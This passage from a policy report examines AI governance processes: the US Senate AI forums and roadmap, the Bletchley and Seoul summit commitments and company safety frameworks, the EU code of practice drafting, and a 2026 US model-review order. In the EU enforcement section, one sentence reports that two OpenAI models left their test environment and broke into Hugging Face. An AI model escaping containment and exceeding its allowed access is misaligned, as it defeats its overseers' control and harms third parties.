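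FACA would probably have applied if a cabinet secretary had convened the same people. The hosts said they wanted the forums to "identify consensus areas", and FACA normally covers an agency that seeks consensus advice from such a group.

The public therefore has only what the hosts chose to release: attendance lists, about a paragraph on each forum, and participants' written statements for every forum except the first. The attendance lists do not always match outside accounts. For example, Miller and the hosts name different people for the Service Employees International Union.

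The summaries also omit objections. At the ninth forum, technology companies asked the government to "make big bets on AI", and Matthew Biggs, the president of a federal workers' union, replied that billions of dollars of public money needed strict oversight. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center warned about exemptions that let security agencies avoid AI safeguards. The hosts' summary reports agreement on "robust investments" and mentions neither objection. The civil liberties argument is in the written statements, but Biggs's reply is public because he described it to a journalist.

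### The roadmap

On May 15, 2024, the four senators published a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It was most specific about money, urging Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that Schmidt had chaired. The commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, attended the second forum, where everyone supported spending at least that much, according to the working group.

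The roadmap mostly referred safety questions to other senators for further study. It encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any "that cannot meet industry standards", which would leave the industry to set those standards. It asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, and when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. It gave clearer support to a comprehensive federal privacy law. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found few calls for explicit guardrails.

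Schumer called the roadmap "balanced". Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference, who had attended the first forum, called it "scant on details" in Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose president had spoken at the sixth forum, credited the forums with educating policymakers but thought the roadmap neglected important public interests.

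### The shadow report

On May 20, EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates replied with a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). It called detailed analysis of the roadmap "futile" and set out its own agenda under eleven headings, with links to 206 sources. It argued that an industry-driven process had led to an industry-friendly result, and that the forums had used up a year in which Congress could have acted on existing proposals. It also noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023.

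Some of its claims are overstated. It gave the technology industry's share of participants across all nine forums as 41%. That matches Miller's count after only six forums, although the full lists give a similar figure for business as a whole. It also said the process had entirely left out AI's effects on the environment, but Miller lists environmental risks among the fourth forum's topics. The roadmap also includes a request for data on how much energy data centres use, though its discussion of energy is mostly about cost and competitiveness.

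The charge that companies shaped the outcome is plausible but hard to prove. Schumer named his policy framework "SAFE Innovation" in June 2023, before the forums began, so the emphasis on innovation may have been the hosts' own. A transcript would help show whether the discussions changed the hosts' minds. The complaint about delay is easier to support, because Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule and said after the seventh forum that legislation was months away.

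### What became law

The Congress that held the forums ended in January 2025 without passing the emergency AI funding, the privacy law or the CREATE AI Act, a roadmap-endorsed bill to give researchers shared computing power. It also passed no ban on deceptive AI election ads before the 2024 vote, although Schumer had called for quick action on elections when he spoke after the first forum. Republicans then took control of the Senate, and Schumer could no longer decide which bills reached the floor.

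The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is the later statute that most clearly matches the roadmap. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The roadmap had supported considering legislation on the subject, but it deserves only limited credit, since the problem already had wide attention and two senators outside the working group, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, led the bill. Congress has also put AI provisions into its annual defence acts, but it was doing that before the forums.

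No comprehensive federal AI law had followed by August 2025, according to an update to *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (Werner, 2024). The roadmap had left Senate committees to decide when the government should test models before release. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a review process himself.

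## The Bletchley and Seoul summits and the company commitments they produced

On November 1 and 2, 2023, the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers, executives, academics and a few campaigners attended by invitation. The companies did not sign a pledge there. South Korea and the UK co-hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, not all of which had been at Bletchley, agreed to a written pledge. Unlike the White House pledges of 2023, it had a deadline.

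### A hundred seats at Bletchley Park

Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, announced that only 100 people would be invited because the venue was small, Verdict reported. The government had chosen the venue, so it was responsible for the limited space.

On October 30, more than 100 organisations and individuals criticised the summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They all called the summit "a closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also thought it focused too much on remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the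 rules", when people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms.

The organisers did let in some critics. The AI Now Institute signed the letter, and its director, Amba Kak, attended both days. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned government leaders and executives that they risked further entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors". Many others could attend only the AI Fringe, a week of events in London and elsewhere that included a broader range of people and subjects.

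On the first day, the countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of AI, and the guests split into closed roundtables. The organisers reviewed the points from each discussion with its chair and published a summary the same day. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the government issued these summaries as chair of the summit and not as government policy. Outsiders could read the main points within hours, much sooner than after the Senate's forums, but nobody had promised to act on them.

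### The session on testing

The second day included a smaller session on testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union, and executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The list does not include China, which had endorsed the declaration the day before, or any civil-society group.

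The governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders test frontier models before and after release, especially for threats to national security. In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety decisions solely to the companies. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to carry out such tests.

No company promised in the statement to hand over an unreleased model. Less than six months later, in April 2024, *Politico* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release and that three had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the new agreements from Seoul "speak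 for themselves". The companies may well have told ministers more at Bletchley than the statement records, but critics had no published promise to hold them to.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul summit took place on May 21 and 22, 2024, mostly in virtual meetings, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. On the first day the two host governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. This group was more international than the one the White House had assembled, with a Chinese developer (Zhipu) and two from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). It also included xAI, which never publicly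 joined the White House pledges. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia signed later.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out three outcomes in eight numbered paragraphs.

1. **Companies manage the risks of their frontier models.** They assess a model before releasing it and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.
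2. **Companies are accountable for safety.** They assign people and resources to keeping the first set of promises and keep their internal governance under review.
3. **Companies are suitably transparent.** They publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders help to assess their models.

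Each company was to show how it had done this by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. A company could change its approach if it gave its reasons publicly.

The second outcome falls short of Bovens's definition of accountability because it leaves each company answering mainly to itself. The companies agreed to share with their home governments some details that they would keep from the public, but the text does not assign any government to check them and sets no penalty.

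### Who met the deadline

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had proposed safety frameworks of this kind in 2023. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, although xAI's was still a draft, and the other two came from Magic and Nvidia.

A later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from late 2025, still put the total at twelve of the 20 signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral, a French company, had missed a deadline tied to a summit in Paris. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 2026, found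 that Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no published framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind dates its first version to May 17, 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The other seven original signatories published theirs only after signing. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI did so in the run-up to the Paris summit, which Wildeford noted with approval in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. Some may also have been preparing for EU rules. Even so, the timing is better evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what companies did than any available for the White House pledges.

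### What the frameworks contained

Publishing a document was the easiest part of the commitments to keep. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

METR's March 2025 report recorded which elements each of the twelve frameworks contained.

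| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | 11 of 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 of 12 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 of 12 |

The companies had thus most often left out the conditions for stopping work on a model, although the Seoul text asked for them directly.

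*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a stricter assessment from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the same companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers scored only the written frameworks, not the companies' conduct, and accepted that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so inexperience cannot account for the whole shortfall.

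The Seoul signatories had agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders often could not assess this. Companies used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity, and wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, even though the signatories had agreed to make changes only if they gave their reasons publicly.

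By July 2026, companies were also backing away from their central promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The central promise has no exception for competition, which weakens any defence that the text allowed the companies' approach to evolve.

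The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, but a panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades. Their grades for safety frameworks suggest that signing made little difference among the lowest-graded companies. Z.ai, which signed at Seoul, got a D-, the same as Alibaba, which did not sign. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both got an F.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

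Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within days offered it to all free users. It advertised the model as beating its rivals by "meaningful margins" but published no safety report. On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests and that the report would follow because this was an "experimental" release.

Fortune (2025) then asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, but Google did not answer that question. TIME reported that 22 days after the release, Google published a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, but the card contained little about safety. On April 28 Google added 17 pages of detailed results, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

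On August 29, sixty members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They made the accusation in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the company's head and organised by PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, to publish a timeline for its safety reports, and to say who had tested each model and when.

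PauseAI's background note, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, based the accusation on two paragraphs of the Seoul text. It accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of Paragraph I, which covers assessing risks before deployment. It alleged an explicit violation of Paragraph VIII, which covers explaining the role of outsiders, because Google had not said whether governments took part, even when reporters asked.

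Google rejected the charge. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google named three of the outside testers to TIME (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said that it had given the model to UK AISI only after releasing it publicly.

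The complaint under paragraph I is weak because Google said it had tested the model before release, and the text calls for companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The complaint under paragraph VIII is much stronger. Google could point out that the text sets no date for the explanation, but on that reading a company could wait until a model was obsolete. Because of the words "if at all", Google could have complied in March by stating in one sentence that no government had tested the model yet.

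Other signatories had similar lapses. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release and said it would not publish one for GPT-4.1 because that was not a frontier model. xAI still had not released a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London, so the letter does not show which company behaved worst.

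Google later came closer to meeting the letter's requests. In November, the month Gemini 3 Pro came out, it published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025). In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three outside testers for Gemini 3 and announced a wider partnership with the UK institute. The letter may have helped, though new legal duties in Europe and California also gave the company reason to make these changes.

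The published text made a difference in this dispute. After Bletchley, critics had only a news report of what companies had agreed to. In 2025 a small campaign group with no inside information could compare a public timeline with two numbered paragraphs of the text, and Google then disclosed information it had withheld since April. Google faced no penalty beyond embarrassment. The politicians who signed the letter could not use it to summon or fine the company, and British ministers had no law to enforce. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, had said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation.

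### Paris, New Delhi and the missing follow-up

The Paris summit was the natural place to review the frameworks, since the companies had promised to publish them by then. The French hosts instead used the event largely to attract investment. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* found no substantial safety commitments in the final declaration, which the US and the UK declined to sign. The summit appointed no one to check the frameworks or pursue the companies that had failed to publish one.

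Paris was also far more open. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasted its broad attendance with the limited guest lists and tight focus on safety at Bletchley and Seoul. Yet many civil-society groups were extremely disappointed, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The broader attendance probably didn't cause this outcome, since France had set out to change the summit's focus, but inviting more people doesn't guarantee stricter safety norms.

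India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Companies there made new voluntary commitments to share data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but the summit set up no public process for checking whether companies had kept their promises from Seoul. That work stayed with METR, SaferAI and other private groups, which can read what companies publish but cannot require them to disclose more.

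California eventually introduced a financial penalty. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they break it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because the fine also depends on what the company chose to write in its framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague.

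## The EU's code of practice: closed sessions inside a published process

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments wrote their own safety frameworks, and no regulator could make them write better ones. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses similar issues but is backed by a statute. The European Commission published three drafts before the final text, and about a thousand people had some chance to comment. The companies that build the models also met the drafters in private, and critics say those meetings helped weaken the text.

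### From the AI Act to a final text

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", the company must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk.

The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which a company can follow to show that it complies. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) allowed nine months for drafting. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, and a board of member states would then judge whether the code was adequate. If it wasn't, the Commission could write common rules itself, so companies could not escape the duties by blocking the code.

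The AI Office appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. It chose them partly for their independence, "including absence of financial interests", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The online opening session on September 30, 2024, drew nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, firms that build on their models, copyright holders, universities and civil society.

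Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on October 23. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced that the Chatham House rule would apply, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised "high-level" minutes to everyone in the wider process, but not to the public. These were closed-door consultations, though the wider process produced public drafts.

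The order of events also helped the companies. Anyone could write to the chairs before the first draft, but only the model developers had a workshop with them. The chairs based the draft on the written consultation and that October workshop, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), and the working groups discussed it only in the week after publication.

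| Stage | What the public could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Working groups, from September 2024 | The chairs' names, the topics and the timetable | A full list of the individuals taking part |
| Developer workshops, from October 2024 | Dates and general topics | The minutes, and who argued for what |
| Drafts of November 14, December 19 and March 11 | The full text | Whose comments led to each change |
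| Final drafting, April to July 2025 | The finished code, on July 10 | Any version between the third draft and the last |

The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The EU's rules on disclosing meetings with lobbyists apply to Commission managers, so they were poorly suited to workshops led by outside experts. Getting documents under the access-to-documents law was slow, as it had been for the EU Internet Forum. In December 2025 a researcher asked for participant lists, workshop minutes and written comments. The Commission first gave a substantive reply on February 10, 2026, when it proposed cutting the request to 15 documents.

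The Commission was more open with a later code, on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission's *First working groups convened* provides the working groups' minutes and a list of participants for public download. This doesn't show whether the Commission would publish minutes of a companies-only session, but it weakens any claim that openness would make drafting unworkable.

### The charge of privileged access

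Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on policy, investigated the process using interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. They published their findings in April 2025, most fully in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the developer workshops, which about 350 other organisations could not attend.

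Those organisations had little chance to speak in the larger meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. Sources told the investigators that the promised minutes of the developer workshops never reached the other participants. Civil society got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, officials said only minor changes were possible.

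In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google also complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those stakeholders did outnumber the developers, but a seat in a meeting of a thousand people with the microphones off gives much less influence than one in a workshop with the drafters.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could contribute equally and "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which says the Commission invited developers to dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation" because they were the code's main addressees.

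That explanation is a better defence than Regnier's. The drafters needed to know which tests were feasible, and the developers had much of that knowledge. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. But the need for technical advice doesn't explain why other participants could not read the minutes. The chairs do not appear to have answered the charge publicly. In their statement on the final safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, they describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

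The last stage was the most closed. Comments on the third draft were due by March 30, 2025, and the public saw no further text until July 10. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version. The allegation is worth taking seriously because Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, but the article cites no document or named witness for it.

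Citing a document seen by Euronews, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign* that the AI Office planned a workshop for the following week on the final code and the "benefits of signing". Companies were therefore due to discuss the final code with officials days before the public could read it, though this does not prove that they had the text.

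### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In June 2025 the two campaign groups took a narrower complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It covered the consultants who supported the drafting but not the developer workshops. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the groups argued that two of the three contractors had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services.

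Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and summarised written comments for the drafters. Leaving comments out of a summary can affect the final text, but nobody has presented a summary that favoured a client. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties did not automatically create a conflict of interest, although they could be a political problem.

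No outcome of the complaint appears to be public. None of the three ongoing AI inquiries that Anjinho named in spring 2026 was about the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One of the three concerns the code's content. A member of the European Parliament complained that the AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model, while the code allows exemptions. Anjinho opened that case on February 19, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*.

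### Discrimination and the list of risks

The published drafts let outsiders follow individual provisions over time, which nobody could do with the White House commitments of 2023. The list of systemic risks is the clearest example, because developers must assess every risk on it.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the first draft's list of risks included cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs added a separate list of risks that companies only had to consider. In the third, they moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory list to this optional one. Developers then had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

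Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked for this move in confidential papers that used identical wording. The papers are good evidence that the two companies coordinated and got what they wanted, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The companies had sent the papers to member states, so the papers do not show what anyone told the chairs in the workshops.

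The chairs also had their own reasons. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, they explained that developers cannot know every use of a general-purpose model, so the firms that build products on it should answer for human rights violations. They also read the Act as covering only risks caused by a model's high-impact capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called that reading too narrow and noted that the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including its co-rapporteur Brando Benifei, expressed "grave concern" in a letter to the Commission.

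Company pressure probably contributed, since the request came first and the chairs knew the code would be worth little if the big developers refused to sign. The minutes of the January 2025 workshops, held between the second and third drafts, might show how much that pressure mattered.

In the final code, the chairs gave the critics part of what they wanted. Every developer must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is still not among them. But developers must also list other risks that could be systemic and consider fundamental rights when they do, though each developer decides what goes on its list.

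### Outside evaluation

The rule on external evaluation developed differently, becoming stricter between the second and third drafts. This happened even though interface (2025), a European technology policy think tank, described compulsory outside assessment before release as "fiercely contested" that March. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards as a whole had become considerably weaker since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

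Trade bodies called the provision "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. One lobbying paper asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional and to encourage it only where, among other conditions, a developer lacked the expertise to assess the risks itself.

The final code keeps the requirement that developers have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions, which are set out in an appendix. A developer is exempt if the model is at least as safe as another whose risks it has already assessed and accepted, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In-house expertise is not an exception. Companies therefore lost the main argument about outside evaluation, though a generous reading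 of "as safe as" could still let many new models through without it. At Seoul, the same companies had promised outside evaluation only "as appropriate".

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

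Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, cited "legal uncertainties" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Nemitz and Oueslati noted that Meta had announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the text was final. Apple is not on the list of signatories either. The Commission had reportedly invited both companies to the developer workshops, so they could help shape the code without having to adopt it.

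Benifei said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He also said that developers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse for not upholding the code.

Signing the code has a practical benefit. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to justify their own methods. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it must comply with the AI Act either way.

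Signatories also continue to meet privately with the regulator in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, the taskforce discussed clauses that let a company change its safety approach when competitors release more dangerous models. Several Seoul signatories had put such conditions on their promises to pause. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office said that companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Outsiders can learn the regulator's position from a short public summary like this one, but not which companies argued against it.

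### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for model developers began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and restrict a model's access to the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for the largest developers means billions. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes these powers, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, covers them article by article.

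Gao also describes three ways for outsiders to raise concerns: a complaints tool open to anyone, a separate procedure for firms that build on a developer's model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. With these, the code comes closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than the White House or Seoul promises did, because a named authority can question and punish the company.

The AI Office has limited resources for using its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reported in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according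 to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

Benifei had already complained that the AI Office was too passive. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Benifei said the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

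## The unpublished US framework for reviewing AI models, August 2026

In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and officials decided to show it only to companies they had invited. The European Commission, by contrast, published the code of practice that came out of its partly private sessions. Outsiders can read the presidential order that called for the US framework, but they depend on a few remarks from an unnamed official and the memories of people who attended the meeting or heard about it to learn what the framework says.

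### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. The company said the model had found thousands of software flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model could also work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time hackers need to prepare an attack.

President Trump had revoked Biden's testing rules on his first day back in office, but his staff now began planning their own review system. They briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI around the end of April, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to get new models first but not to block their release. In public, a White House official called talk of executive orders "speculation". On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements with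 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. The department's testing centre was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The White House planned a signing ceremony for May 21 and invited top AI executives, but called it off hours beforehand (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Politico reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had urged the President to reconsider, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding (*White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

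Politico published a leaked copy of the draft the next day. Pompilio noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) that Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified two notable changes from the draft. The Commerce Secretary was added to the officials to be consulted, and the government's maximum period of early access to a model fell from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days. Because the draft leaked, outsiders can at least see that the main change favored the industry.

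### How the order works

Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates the review in one short section. It has four steps:

1. **Benchmarks.** The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
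2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. **Submission.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
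4. **Early access.** The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" that receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The third and fourth steps needed more detail, which the agencies had to supply by designing a voluntary framework "with AI developers." The order therefore gave companies, but no one else outside government, a part in writing the rules.

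Under the order, the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", who get the model before the public does. Officials could therefore have a model well over a month before ordinary users. Most accounts, including those of King & Spalding and Reuters, instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

The threshold also depends only on cyber skills. The 2023 White House pledges named biological weapons, self-copying and discrimination among the risks companies should test for. A model that was dangerous in one of those ways but poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

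A separate clause states that none of this authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats this and says the administration will not pick winners and losers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute authorising it, and the order cites none.

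The order gives officials no power to delay a release or demand a repair if testing reveals something alarming, and it does not require them to publish what they find. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's designation, or a company that fails to become a trusted partner, cannot base a lawsuit on the order.

Senators reacted quickly, according to King & Spalding. Mark Warner, a Democrat, supported testing before release and wanted the NSA to lead it. Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he would make reporting and monitoring compulsory. Bernie Sanders, an independent, complained that the voluntary order did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

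### Export controls in June

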